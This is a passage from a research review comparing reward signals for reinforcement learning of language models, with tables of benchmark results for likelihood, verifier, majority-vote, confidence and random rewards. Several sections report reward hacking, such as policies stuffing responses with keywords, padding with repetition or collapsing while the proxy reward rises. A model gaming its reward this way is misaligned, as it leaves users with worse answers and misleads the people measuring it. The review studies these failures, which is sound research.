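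Two further explanations remain speculative. The first is that learning to use long reasoning may take longer, because with more tokens it is harder to work out which of them helped. But in that case the length penalties should have helped, and the probability reward should also have caused a dip on short answers. The second is that a model can do the necessary computation while writing a long answer, but not while writing one of three tokens. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest testing this on datasets with answers of intermediate length.

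The reward may also be part of the problem. A theorem can have several good proofs, and reasoning that commits to one lowers the probability of a reference proof that takes another route. Brief, vague reasoning avoids that risk. None of the experiments separates this effect from the others.

### What longer training with JEPO changes

Tang and colleagues obtained a better result on proofs from the same source. They trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. At both sizes, the models trained with JEPO predicted held-out proofs better than those trained with supervised fine-tuning for the same number of passes through the data, and their performance leveled off at a better value. The reasoning before a proof evidently did not vanish, since Tang and colleagues describe it as typically a high-level outline.

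Several differences could explain the disagreement. According to Kwiatkowski and colleagues, the JEPO runs lasted about ten times as long. The JEPO runs also used 64 or 128 prompts per update instead of 8, and a learning rate 25 times lower. Their models were larger too, and a larger model may write more useful outlines.

Comparing the methods after the same number of passes through the data favors JEPO, which generates four pieces of reasoning for every prompt on each pass. Supervised fine-tuning generates nothing, so it could have made many more passes with the same compute. Those passes might not have closed the gap, though, because its curve was also flattening at a worse level. The result suggests that reasoning can eventually improve the prediction of long answers, but that this takes much more compute than reinforcement learning on short answers.

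Much of JEPO's progress on proofs depends on the supervised term in its gradient. When Tang and colleagues cut that term's weight to 0.01, the 70-billion-parameter model improved far more slowly. When they removed the term, leaving only the likelihood reward for the reasoning, the model stalled at a worse level.

They also tested a mixed set of about 22,000 Numina problems with final answers, at least 40% of which SymPy cannot check. Gold rewards improved the SymPy score slightly faster than JEPO. When the scoring also counted answers that SymPy rejected but a prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama model accepted, JEPO finished slightly ahead, especially on the problems SymPy could not check. A combined method used the gold reward when at least one of the four rollouts was correct and JEPO otherwise, and it did about as well as the better of the two on both scores. This seems a sensible way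 to use a checker that covers only part of a dataset.

### Likelihood rewards against trained verifiers

Outside mathematics, the main alternative to these rewards is a model that compares the policy's answer with the reference. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions from many subjects, all with very short reference answers. Their baseline used Ma and colleagues' verifier for its reward. They tested the models on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, two large sets of multiple-choice questions across many fields.

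| Model and test | Untrained | Trained verifier | VeriFree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, MMLU-Pro | 33.3 | 47.0 | 46.9 |
| 4B, MMLU-Pro | 47.2 | 63.0 | 63.5 |
| 8B, MMLU-Pro | 59.8 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| 1.7B, SuperGPQA | 17.4 | 24.5 | 24.8 |
| 4B, SuperGPQA | 24.7 | 34.3 | 35.1 |
| 8B, SuperGPQA | 31.0 | 37.1 | 38.0 |

VeriFree matched the verifier on average and was usually slightly better, but the differences were larger on some subjects and went in both directions. At 4 billion parameters, VeriFree led by 3.4 points on the physics questions in MMLU-Pro and trailed by 3.6 on the health questions.

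The baseline's reward also included the verifier's usual length penalty and a penalty for bad formatting, so some of the gap may come from those penalties rather than from the source of the reward. Multiple-choice tests don't measure how well a policy words its own answers, which is where a verifier that accepts paraphrases should help most.

Zhou and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter model learned in fewer steps with VeriFree, which they credit to its less noisy gradient, but the verifier's errors could produce the same pattern. Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared the probability reward with exact matching, which isolates the effect of noise better because the two rewards have the same expected value. The probability reward gained 0.4 to 3.2 points under greedy decoding and nothing under sampling. Reducing the noise therefore appears to have a modest effect on the final policy.

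Yu and colleagues ran a wider comparison with Qwen2.5-7B. They trained on 77,000 non-mathematical questions from WebInstruct, which Zhou and colleagues also used. The last column averages scores on the held-out WebInstruct questions, TheoremQA (questions that require applying a theorem), MMLU-Pro and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| Reward | Held-out WebInstruct | TheoremQA | Average of four general tests |
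|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 60.4 | 41.4 | 44.9 |
| Rule checker | 75.3 | 52.2 | 54.7 |
| Trained verifier | 74.5 | 52.1 | 54.8 |
| VeriFree | 72.5 | 47.6 | 52.6 |
| RLPR | 75.5 | 55.4 | 56.1 |

Only the rule checker and RLPR rows come close to differing only in the reward. The verifier row appears to be the model that Ma and colleagues released, with its own training data and settings. For VeriFree, Yu and colleagues ran the official code with the prompt that worked better for it.

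On the held-out WebInstruct questions, which most resemble the training data, RLPR and the rule checker practically tied. The tie is surprising because RLPR's reward ranked responses to such questions far better in the audit by Yu and colleagues. But the rule checker mostly errs by rejecting correct answers, which should slow learning more than misdirect it. RLPR's lead on TheoremQA is larger, but that benchmark has only 747 questions, so each score has a standard error of up to 1.8 points.

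VeriFree did worse than the trained verifier here but better in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues. The two sets of experiments used different starting models and data. Also, the newly proposed method does best in each paper, which usually means that its developers tuned it more carefully than the baselines. When Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on VeriFree's dataset with three prompt templates, RLPR's score hardly varied, but VeriFree lost 8 points with its own template.

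RLPR's comparison of reward formulas is more decisive. Replacing the mean token probability with the product cut accuracy on TheoremQA from 55.4% to 33.5%, well below the untrained model. VeriFree, which uses the product only on very short answers, did not fail this way. Removing RLPR's base score lowered TheoremQA accuracy by 2.7 points, and removing its filter for prompts with similar rewards lowered it by 2.9.

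RLPR's reward may also help where a rule checker already works, but the evidence is mixed. Yu and colleagues trained on mathematics problems with the rule checker alone and with both rewards together. Using both raised the score on TheoremQA from 44.8% to 48.8% but lowered the score on Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, from 50.0% to 49.0%.

Xiao and colleagues compared more of these rewards in a single setup. They trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using exact matching, a rule checker, the trained verifier of Ma and colleagues, VeriFree, and their own reward, CER. All runs used RLOO with 16 rollouts per prompt. After training on 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics, CER had the highest average of any single reward, and only a combination of CER and the rule checker did better. After training on MATH, CER did about as well as the rule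 checker and better than the trained verifier. Crediting paraphrases therefore seems to help most where answers vary in wording.

### Five rewards on the same open-ended prompts

For ordinary requests, such as explaining something or writing a letter, the best comparison is by Jiang and colleagues. They trained two Qwen2.5 base models and an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 model on 10,000 open-ended prompts. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had written the reference responses. All the reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt, and the results are averages of three runs. The rewards were:

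- random numbers, as a control
- BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a response shares with the reference
- RLPR
- an 8-billion-parameter reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, trained on curated preference data
- GPT-4o-mini as a rubric judge
- RLVRR (reinforcement learning with verifiable reference-based rewards), which is their own method

RLVRR uses a separate language model, GPT-4o-mini, only before training. For each prompt, GPT-4o-mini lists the points a good answer must cover and picks keywords for each point from the reference answer. It also writes small programs that check style features such as length and headings. During training, the content score measures how much of the keyword sequence appears in the response in the same order. The style score is a weighted sum of the checks, and the reward is the average of the two scores.

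The first figure in each cell below is the average over five open-ended tests, and the second is the average over MMLU (general knowledge), ARC (school science), MATH and HumanEval.

| Training | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 / 65.7 | 11.6 / 74.9 | 40.9 / 69.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, same prompts | 26.7 / 68.8 | 36.3 / 77.5 | 43.1 / 68.0 |
| Random reward | 11.0 / 65.5 | 12.6 / 74.4 | 12.7 / 63.5 |
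| BLEU | 23.8 / 68.0 | 31.6 / 75.8 | 39.4 / 68.6 |
| RLPR | 27.5 / 68.1 | 36.7 / 75.7 | 43.3 / 69.1 |
| Rubric judge | 28.3 / 67.2 | 37.2 / 76.3 | 43.5 / 68.7 |
| Reward model | 28.8 / 69.0 | 37.3 / 77.1 | 44.3 / 69.6 |
| RLVRR | 31.1 / 70.0 | 39.8 / 78.2 | 46.3 / 70.2 |

On the open-ended tests, RLPR trailed the reward model by 0.6 to 1.3 points and the rubric judge by 0.2 to 0.8. It beat supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts by only 0.2 to 0.8. Using a different measure, Kwiatkowski and colleagues also found that a likelihood reward does about as well as imitating the reference on long answers.

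RLVRR did best in every column, and it also beat supervised fine-tuning on ten times as much data. Its advantage may be somewhat inflated, because Jiang and colleagues first discarded examples whose reference answers scored poorly under RLVRR's own rules, which left all the methods with prompts that suit RLVRR. Still, RLVRR leads RLPR by 3.0 to 3.6 points, several times the gap between RLPR and either judge. A reference answer evidently contains more usable information than its token probabilities alone provide.

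Computing RLVRR's reward without a model during training does not by itself prevent reward hacking. When Jiang and colleagues counted matching keywords while ignoring order and repetition, the 3-billion-parameter policy learned to write very long responses full of keywords, and its open-ended average fell from 31.1 to 17.8.

The figures for other tasks vary less and need careful interpretation. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, every reward except the random one raised the average, but most of the increase came from ARC. Even random rewards raised the MATH score from 54.0% to 59.7%, an oddity of Qwen models. The reward model did no better, at 59.6%. On these tests, RLPR and the rubric judge scored below supervised fine-tuning for the two Qwen models and above it for Llama.

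Jiang and colleagues also combined training on mathematics with training on open-ended prompts. After training on 10,000 mathematics problems with gold rewards, the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 51.9% on six mathematics tests but only 22.6 on the open-ended ones. When half the training data was mathematics with gold rewards and half was open-ended prompts with RLVRR, the averages were 51.9% and 30.7. With the reward model in place of RLVRR, the same mixture gave 50.4% and 28.2.

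### When a judge also marks the test

GPT-4.1-mini, another OpenAI model, scored four of the five open-ended tests, with some help from rules on one. This could favor the policies trained with a judge. A policy trained to score well with one language model has probably learned some habits that raise its scores with others, such as writing long responses, using headings and sounding confident, whether or not they make the response more useful. The risk is greatest for policies trained with the rubric judge, which comes from the same company as the evaluator and may favor the same features. The evaluator could also favor policies that learned from GPT-4o-mini's reference responses, including the RLPR and RLVRR policies.

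IFEval is the only open-ended test without a judge. It uses programs to check whether a response follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit. On IFEval, the reward model beat RLPR by only 0.2 points for the smaller Qwen model, 0.6 for the larger one and 1.4 for Llama. The rubric judge beat RLPR by 2.8, 1.3 and 0.8 points respectively, so its lead does not come only from the evaluator's preferences.

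The reward model's lead is more doubtful. For the smaller Qwen model, most of it comes from Arena-Hard, a set of technical requests where the evaluator preferred the reward model's policy 5.1 points more often. The gap was 0.6 points on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects its score for length. Jiang and colleagues observed that training with the reward model kept favoring long responses, so length may account for part of the difference on Arena-Hard. In one example they print, the question was whether Facebook had changed its name. The policies trained with BLEU and the reward model answered at length that it had not, while the supervised fine-tuned model gave the correct answer in one sentence. A single chosen example proves little, but it shows the kind of error that an evaluator that favors detail might overlook.

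Human ratings, or evaluators from a different developer, would help show how much of the small gap between judges and likelihood rewards is real. The averages would still need to be interpreted carefully because they combine MT-Bench ratings, which have a maximum of 10, with percentage scores.

### Majority votes against gold rewards

TTRL has produced some of the largest gains of any reward without reference answers. Mehrish and Vascon used it as the baseline for CoRE and ran both on seven models, mostly with mathematics problems. Across 42 combinations of model and test, with three runs each, TTRL raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 points and CoRE by 21.7, compared with the untrained models. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, TTRL raised MATH-500 from 47.9% to 85.0% and AIME 2024 from 6.7% to 41.1%.

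The gains depend heavily on what the model can already do. DeepSeek-Math-7B rose from 18.7% to 51.7% on MATH-500 but fell from 2.6% to 1.7% on AIME 2024. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test where wrong answers are more likely to match, Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 23.5% to 21.2%.

These figures can't be used to compare a vote with a gold reward, because no run was trained on the reference answers. TTRL trains on the test questions, which is legitimate if the aim is to solve those questions, but learning to solve new ones is a different task. The untrained model is also a weak baseline, particularly for Qwen models that can improve when trained with random rewards.

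Yu and colleagues list TTRL next to gold rewards, but the policies they compare were trained on different data. TTRL scored 82.1% on MATH-500 after training on the MATH-500 questions themselves, while the policy trained with their rule checker scored 76.5% after training on no mathematics. On the four general tests, TTRL scored lower, 50.5% to 54.7%, because the other policy's training data was closer to those tests.

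The fairest comparison is still a short one by Wilson and colleagues on a single model. Training on majority votes achieved about 90% of the gold reward's gain in single-rollout accuracy but only about a quarter of its gain in majority accuracy. This suggests that training on majority votes mostly teaches a policy to reliably give the answers it could already reach by voting.

### Gaps in the comparison

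Each row below shows which rewards appear in the experiments above with a shared set of training prompts.

| Training task | Gold | Reference-likelihood | Learned judge | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short mathematics answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Against gold only |
| Short answers in other subjects | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Proofs | Not available | Yes | No | No |
| Open-ended prompts | Not available | Yes | Yes | No |

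None of these runs uses a pure confidence reward. On proofs, the only comparisons are between likelihood rewards and supervised fine-tuning, so it is unknown whether training with a judge that can follow an argument would work better than either.

The main missing comparison is between consensus rewards and judge rewards on free text. *Compute as Teacher* (Jayalath, Goel and colleagues, 2025), which turns additional sampling into supervision without reference answers, might fill this gap. However, Kwiatkowski and colleagues class it among the methods that use a language model as a judge, so a good result for it would not show that agreement alone is enough. EMPO has a milder form of this problem because it also relies on a second model for free text. A clean test would train one policy on agreement and another on a judge's scores, using the same open-ended prompts, and have people compare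 the responses.

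## Performance on other tasks and in other model families

The best-known results for confidence rewards, which the comparisons above left out, come from out-of-domain tests.

### Confidence rewards, from mathematics to code

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, once with gold rewards and once with Intuitor's self-certainty reward, using the same settings. They then tested the models on two code benchmarks with greedy decoding. LiveCodeBench tests whether a model can write programs that solve contest problems, and CRUXEval-O tests whether it can predict the output of a short Python function. They repeated the experiment with an instruction-tuned Llama model and a fine-tuned version of OLMo 2, a model whose developers published its training data. Each cell gives percent accuracy before this training, after training with gold rewards, and after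 training with Intuitor, in that order.

| Model | MATH | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.4 / 63.6 / 61.2 | 9.3 / 8.5 / 15.3 | 23.6 / 34.1 / 41.6 | 37.7 / 40.3 / 37.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6 / 75.0 / 75.0 | 2.6 / 20.0 / 19.0 | 17.8 / 53.8 / 57.4 | 49.7 / 51.1 / 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 67.4 / 75.8 / 77.0 | 22.0 / 29.6 / 30.0 | 49.1 / 52.0 / 56.0 | 56.5 / 57.8 / 58.3 |
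| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.6 / 49.4 / 47.6 | 10.6 / 12.7 / 13.4 | 26.5 / 26.6 / 29.3 | 34.0 / 36.1 / 35.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 30.2 / 37.4 / 37.2 | 2.3 / 2.8 / 2.8 | 23.8 / 21.8 / 21.5 | 29.5 / 29.6 / 29.1 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that Intuitor generalizes better than gold rewards because it scores the whole response and not only the final answer. The evidence for this comes mostly from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. On the larger Qwen models, the two methods score within a point of each other on LiveCodeBench, though Intuitor leads by about 4 points on CRUXEval-O. On OLMo, neither reward transferred to code.

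Even the result on the small model depends on the strength of the KL penalty, β. Without the penalty, Intuitor's LiveCodeBench score was 8.1%, below the untrained model's. It was 9.0% with β = 0.0001, 15.3% with the default of 0.005, and 13.0% with 0.01. Accuracy on MATH hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues did not vary the penalty for the gold reward, so the 8.5% score with that reward may also be due to a poorly chosen penalty.

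Much of the improvement on code probably comes from learning to answer in the expected form. The untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored lower on LiveCodeBench than the 3-billion-parameter one, which would make little sense if the scores reflected only programming skill. Given a chat-style prompt, the larger model tended to solve the problem and then start on an unrelated one. Intuitor changed scores by −0.4 to +1.8 points on MMLU-Pro, the only test that kept its own prompt format. Zhao and colleagues also trained the 3-billion-parameter model with Intuitor on 3,200 programming problems, at a lower learning rate. It reached 15.3% on LiveCodeBench, the same as after training on mathematics.

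When Zhao and colleagues read the code-trained policy's answers to ten LiveCodeBench questions, they found that it first stopped writing invalid code and later began to reason in words before programming. Reasoning in words before answering could help in many subjects. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4.1 compares responses to ordinary requests, OLMo and all four tested sizes of Qwen2.5 did better when trained with Intuitor than with gold rewards, but Llama did not.

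A majority vote transferred much as gold rewards did. On the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, it gave 8.6% on LiveCodeBench and 29.9% on CRUXEval-O.

### Better formatting, then worse reasoning

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, separated formatting from reasoning. They trained several Qwen models on MATH with self-certainty, token-level entropy or mean log-probability as the reward, and tested them only on mathematics. For Qwen2.5-3B, they sorted the responses to MATH-500 by whether the answer was correct and whether it was in the required format:

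| Training step | Correct, right format | Correct, wrong format | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

(The paper gives 235 as the last total, but this appears to be the number of wrong answers.) With self-certainty, measured accuracy rose from 52.4% to 58.3% in the first 20 steps, fell back to 52.6% by step 40, and was 45.4% at step 80. The table suggests formatting accounts for the whole early gain, because the model found no more correct answers at step 20 than before training, and soon afterward it found fewer.

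Many of the badly formatted responses had run out of tokens. In one example, an untrained Qwen3-1.7B model worked out the correct answer, 9/256, then kept checking it until it reached the 3,072-token limit without stating a final answer. Training made the models stop sooner, and eventually too soon. On a problem about polynomial remainders, a policy at step 80 added 5x + 7x − 12x − 8x − 5x, got −5x instead of −13x, and did not check. Over 80 steps of training with self-certainty, words such as "wait", "but" and "perhaps" became about a third less frequent in Qwen3-1.7B's responses.

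With token-level entropy as the reward, Qwen3-4B rose from 59.1% to 78.8% on MATH-500 but fell from 50.0% to 30.8% on AIME 2025. The token limit may also explain this difference. AIME responses could be 20,480 tokens long, so a policy that stopped early gained little there and lost the chance to correct its mistakes. The AIME figures are noisy as well.

Instruction-tuned models did worse. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored below its starting accuracy on MATH-500 and GSM8K at every checkpoint with all three rewards. After 80 steps with self-certainty as the reward, its accuracy had dropped from 63.6% to 49.6% on MATH-500 and from 86.0% to 74.5% on GSM8K.

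Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model's initial entropy, since an already confident model has little uncertainty left to remove. To test this, they averaged the weights of the base and instruction-tuned models in different proportions. Mixtures with up to 15% of the instruction-tuned model started with an entropy of 0.49 or more and improved with training. At 20%, entropy started at 0.44 and training helped little or not at all.

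But mixing in the instruction-tuned model presumably also improves formatting, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Other results suggest that entropy is not the full explanation. In majority-vote training by He and colleagues, base models from the Qwen and Llama families started with higher entropy than their fine-tuned relatives, yet their rewards became unreliable sooner. The Llama and OLMo models in the first table had also been through supervised fine-tuning, and both improved on MATH with Intuitor. Models can therefore still improve after instruction tuning, though it removes one easy source of improvement.

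### Confidence rewards trained on code

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), including two of Intuitor's developers, ran the opposite experiment in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, training on code and testing on both code and mathematics. They trained on 6,753 programming problems and compared a gold reward, based on running test cases, with self-certainty, token-level entropy, mean log-probability and *probability disparity*, the average gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. They left out majority voting because it is hard to tell whether two programs are equivalent without running them.

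The table gives single-rollout accuracy. LiveCodeBench v5 contains problems from August 2024 to February 2025, and v6 contains problems from February to May 2025.

| Model and test | Gold | Best confidence reward | Random reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, LiveCodeBench v5 | 18.5 | 14.5 | 15.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 29.8 | Below 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, LiveCodeBench v5 | 22.1 | 17.1 | 15.5 |
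| Qwen3-4B, LiveCodeBench v5 | 34.6 | 41.5 | Not run |
| Qwen3-4B, LiveCodeBench v6 | 26.5 | 26.3 | Not run |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 64.7 | 62.9 | Not run |

(The random-reward policy for Qwen2.5-Coder could write up to 16,000 tokens in the test instead of 8,000. The longer limit made little difference to the gold-reward policy.)

After training on code, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored higher on AIME with random rewards than with any of the four confidence rewards. Probability disparity also reduced the range of problems the policy could solve. In a related run with shorter training responses, its pass@32 on AIME 2024 fell from 76.7% to 60.0% between steps 80 and 105. Gold rewards also gave the best accuracy on AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench v6, which both contain questions written after the model's release.

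These results look very different from Intuitor's, but the starting models were also different. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B had already been trained on 800,000 reasoning examples, so it had much less to gain from learning to answer in the right form. Confidence rewards helped briefly. In the main experiment, the model trained with token-level entropy scored 16.6% on LiveCodeBench v5 at step 30, higher than the gold reward's 15.4% at step 100, but its score then declined.

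Qwen3-4B is the exception. With self-certainty, it beat the gold-reward policy by almost 7 points on LiveCodeBench v5, and the lead lasted until training ended at step 105. Jin and colleagues suggest that confidence rewards work better once a model is capable enough, but the lead disappears on v6. Qwen3 came out in April 2025, so its training data is more likely to include the older problems, and a confidence reward could favor solutions the model has memorized. The v6 problems may also be harder in a way that hides the difference. A random-reward run might have helped to settle this, but Jin and colleagues did one for every model except Qwen3-4B.

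### Training on a few wrong labels

He and colleagues tested transfer on a much smaller scale. They chose six MATH-500 problems on which the policy's most confident rollout was usually wrong. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each problem separately, for 100 passes, with mean log-probability as the reward. This mostly reinforced wrong answers. They also tracked the model's greedy answers to two other problems, and both went from wrong to correct.

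This shows that reinforcing a wrong answer to one problem need not damage the answers to others, but it gives very little evidence of how often training would help. The two test problems were also unusual because, in the earlier experiment on 25 single problems, they were the only ones that training on the problem itself had corrected. The model was therefore probably close to the right answers already. He and colleagues did not report how many previously correct answers became wrong.

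The result is also hard to explain by sharpening alone. Concentrating every token distribution would not change greedy answers, because the most probable token would stay the same. Training must have changed something broader, perhaps how the model lays out its work or when it stops.

A second experiment, by He and colleagues, provides better evidence. They sampled 64 rollouts per problem and selected 32 problems on which a wrong answer won the vote with more than 40% of the rollouts. They then trained on these problems with a majority-vote reward. After step 100, every pseudo-label was wrong, yet accuracy improved on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 (another set of competition problems). Correct labels on other prompts could explain the results of the experiments by Wilson and colleagues, but they cannot explain this improvement because there were almost none. The vote still gave a reward of 0 to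 wrong answers that differed from the label, which could explain the gain. But the gain may equally be the kind that Qwen models show with random rewards, and there was no random-reward run for comparison.

### Likelihood rewards and judges

There is less evidence on transfer for reference-likelihood rewards. Zhou and colleagues retrained VeriFree without any mathematics data, and accuracy on mathematics tests still rose. Yu and colleagues also used no mathematics data in their main RLPR experiments, and mathematics results improved for Qwen, Llama and Gemma models.

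The policy that Yu and colleagues trained with a rule checker on the same questions also did well on MATH-500, so this transfer is not specific to likelihood rewards. Training on questions from many subjects may teach reasoning that carries over to mathematics, or it may only teach a base model to finish its answers properly. Counting correct answers regardless of format, as *No Free Lunch* does, would help distinguish these explanations.

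Policies trained with judges have mostly been tested on tasks similar to those they were trained on. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang and colleagues trained small Qwen policies on about 17,000 medical questions from RaR-Medicine and tested them on HealthBench. They trained others on about 16,000 questions from RaR-Science and tested them on ResearchQA, whose questions and rubrics come from survey articles in 75 academic fields. They also held out 500 questions from each RaR dataset for testing. In *Grad2Reward*, Zhang and colleagues split each of their datasets into training and test questions, so their main results are in-domain.

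Replacing a 3-billion-parameter judge with a 20-billion-parameter one raised scores by an average of 1.5 points on held-out questions from the training dataset, but by only about 0.8 on the new datasets, HealthBench and ResearchQA. Switching the larger judge from true-or-false verdicts to ratings helped more on the new datasets, adding an average of 1.6 points there and 0.6 on the held-out questions. Several of these differences are no larger than the variation between repeated runs.

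These comparisons do not include the untrained policies, so it is harder to say how much the training itself transferred. The closest figures come from the same paper's experiments on search at test time, where the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter policy scored 26.4% on RaR-Medicine and 36.5% on RaR-Science. The trained versions scored 23.9% to 28.5% on RaR-Medicine and 30.2% to 34.9% on RaR-Science, depending on the judge and its instructions. The two sets of experiments may differ in prompts or sampling, so these scores don't prove that training failed, but they are a reason to want a baseline tested under the same conditions.

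Moving from one medical dataset to another is also a mild shift. All four tests use a language model and a rubric to score responses, so a policy that learns to list everything a rubric might mention could do well on all of them. Jiang and colleagues did include distant tasks, such as school science and programming, in their comparison, and found that training with judges on open-ended prompts changed average scores by only a few points.

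### Why random rewards can help

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for gold rewards. Rewarding wrong answers also helped. Llama and OLMo models gained little from such rewards. A large gain on a Qwen model may therefore be almost no evidence about the quality of the reward being tested.

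Shao and colleagues argue that GRPO's clipping makes random rewards favor, on average, whatever the model already tends to write. Without clipping, the effect of random rewards on the policy should average to zero, because any response is as likely to get a high reward as a low one. When trainers make several updates on one batch of rollouts, the usual clipping limit is a 20% change from a token's original probability. A token that started at 0.02 reaches the upper limit at 0.024. Above that, GRPO ignores positive advantages but still applies negative ones, which push the probability back down. A token that started at 0.90 would reach the upper limit at 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping never pushes it down this way. If its probability falls below 0.72, GRPO ignores negative advantages but still applies positive ones, which push it back up.

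One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B is writing Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. The model does this in about 65% of its responses, and these are more often correct than the rest. After training with random rewards, the share was above 90%. When Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain. This explanation also accounts for the results with Llama and OLMo, which have no equally helpful habit to strengthen.

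The clipping explanation does not fit every case. He et al. normally make only one update per batch, so clipping has no effect. If they did the same with the 32 wrongly labeled problems, something else must explain the gain there.

A model's pretraining data may include the test questions, a problem called contamination. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and had them continue it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the questions, and Llama 3.1 8B for 3.8%. On problems published after the Qwen model's release, Qwen's rate dropped to zero. Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in any model's training data. Accurate rewards gave steady improvement on these problems, but random and wrong rewards did not.

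This is strong evidence that MATH-500 is a poor test for these models. It doesn't explain how a random reward would bring out remembered answers, so contamination and clipping may both contribute.

**Model strength.** In *Exploration v.s. Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) agree that clipping makes a policy more deterministic, but argue that this is not enough to raise accuracy. In their view, random rewards harm a strong model less, so it can improve even without contamination. They support this with experiments on Llama, QwQ and Qwen2.5-Math models.

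Suppose each of eight rollouts gets a reward of 1 or 0 by coin toss. After subtracting the group's mean, the total reward of the correct rollouts averages zero, however many there are. Its standard deviation is 0.71 if four rollouts are correct but 0.47 if seven are, so there is less random movement in a strong model, and also in a weak model with only one correct rollout. This seems the least complete of the three explanations, because it shows why random rewards might do little harm, but an average of zero gives no reason for accuracy to rise.

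### Controls for a credible comparison

The effect of random rewards varies so much between setups that one research group cannot rely on another's result. Jiang and colleagues found that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on MATH, but Zhao and colleagues found that they severely damaged the same base model. The learning rate may partly explain this. Zhao and colleagues normally trained the model at 3 × 10⁻⁵, 30 times the rate that He and colleagues and Jin and colleagues used, and larger steps make random changes to the weights more destructive.

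A credible test of a reward would therefore need:

- a random-reward run with the same model, prompts, learning rate, clipping and number of steps
- a run that rewards only correct formatting, or a count of correct answers regardless of format before and after training
- at least one model from outside the Qwen family, especially as Intuitor's updates agreed less well with gold updates on Llama
- both a base model and an instruction-tuned one
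- test questions that are newer than the model or freshly generated
- a stopping point chosen without looking at test accuracy, since many confidence-trained policies peak early and picking the best checkpoint requires the labels that the method is supposed to do without

No experiment in the table below has all of the first three controls.

| Experiment | Gold-reward run | Random-reward run | Formatting measured separately | Model outside the Qwen family |
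|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, mathematics to code | Yes | One model | No | Llama and OLMo |
| Zhang and colleagues, *No Free Lunch* | No | No | One model | No |
| Jin and colleagues, code to mathematics | Yes | Two of three models | No | No |
| He and colleagues, 32 wrong votes | No | No | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues, rubric judges | Not available | No | No | No |

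## Reward hacking and collapse in longer training

Many policies trained with intrinsic rewards peak early, so a short run or a well-chosen checkpoint can hide the later decline. Longer runs fail in different ways, and the reward's formula usually determines how.

### Five intrinsic rewards on one model

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with majority-vote rewards and once with gold rewards. Early in training, the majority-vote model did at least as well as the gold-reward model on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Later its accuracy fell while its vote reward kept rising. *Reward accuracy*, the share of rollouts whose vote reward equals their gold reward, also fell.

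They then tuned the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the KL penalty and the number of rollouts for each of five intrinsic rewards. Mini-batch size and rollout number made a clear difference, but results eventually got worse under nearly every setting. When they combined the most stable choices and trained for longer, the policy still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after about four passes through the problems.

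He and colleagues conclude that collapse is a fundamental limit of intrinsic rewards, but their tuning experiments show only that adjusting these settings did not prevent it in one small base model. The timing of collapse depends heavily on the starting model. In a comparison of four models, reward accuracy fell almost to zero by step 40 for Llama 3.1 8B and by step 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. For R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, it stayed above 80% until the run ended, and it is not known whether it would have fallen in a longer run.

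The five rewards also failed in different ways. With majority voting and self-certainty, performance declined slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data. With sequence probability, responses became very short, as expected, because a product of token probabilities shrinks as tokens are added. With token-level entropy and mean log-probability, the policy padded its responses with repeated text.

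He and colleagues suggest fixing the short responses by averaging over tokens. But mean log-probability is such an average, and it led to repetition, so this fix would probably replace short responses with repetitive ones.

### Small training sets

Training on fewer problems prevented collapse in experiments by He et al. They drew subsets of between 32 and 16,384 problems from DAPO-17k and trained on each for 600 steps, with 32 problems per step. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but ended in reward hacking with 512 or more. The outcomes for 32 and 512 problems were the same across three random seeds.

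The proposed explanation is that a policy can memorize answers to a few problems without changing its general behavior. A policy trained for 600 steps on 32 problems had a KL divergence from the starting model of only 0.057, about half that of a policy trained on 512 problems.

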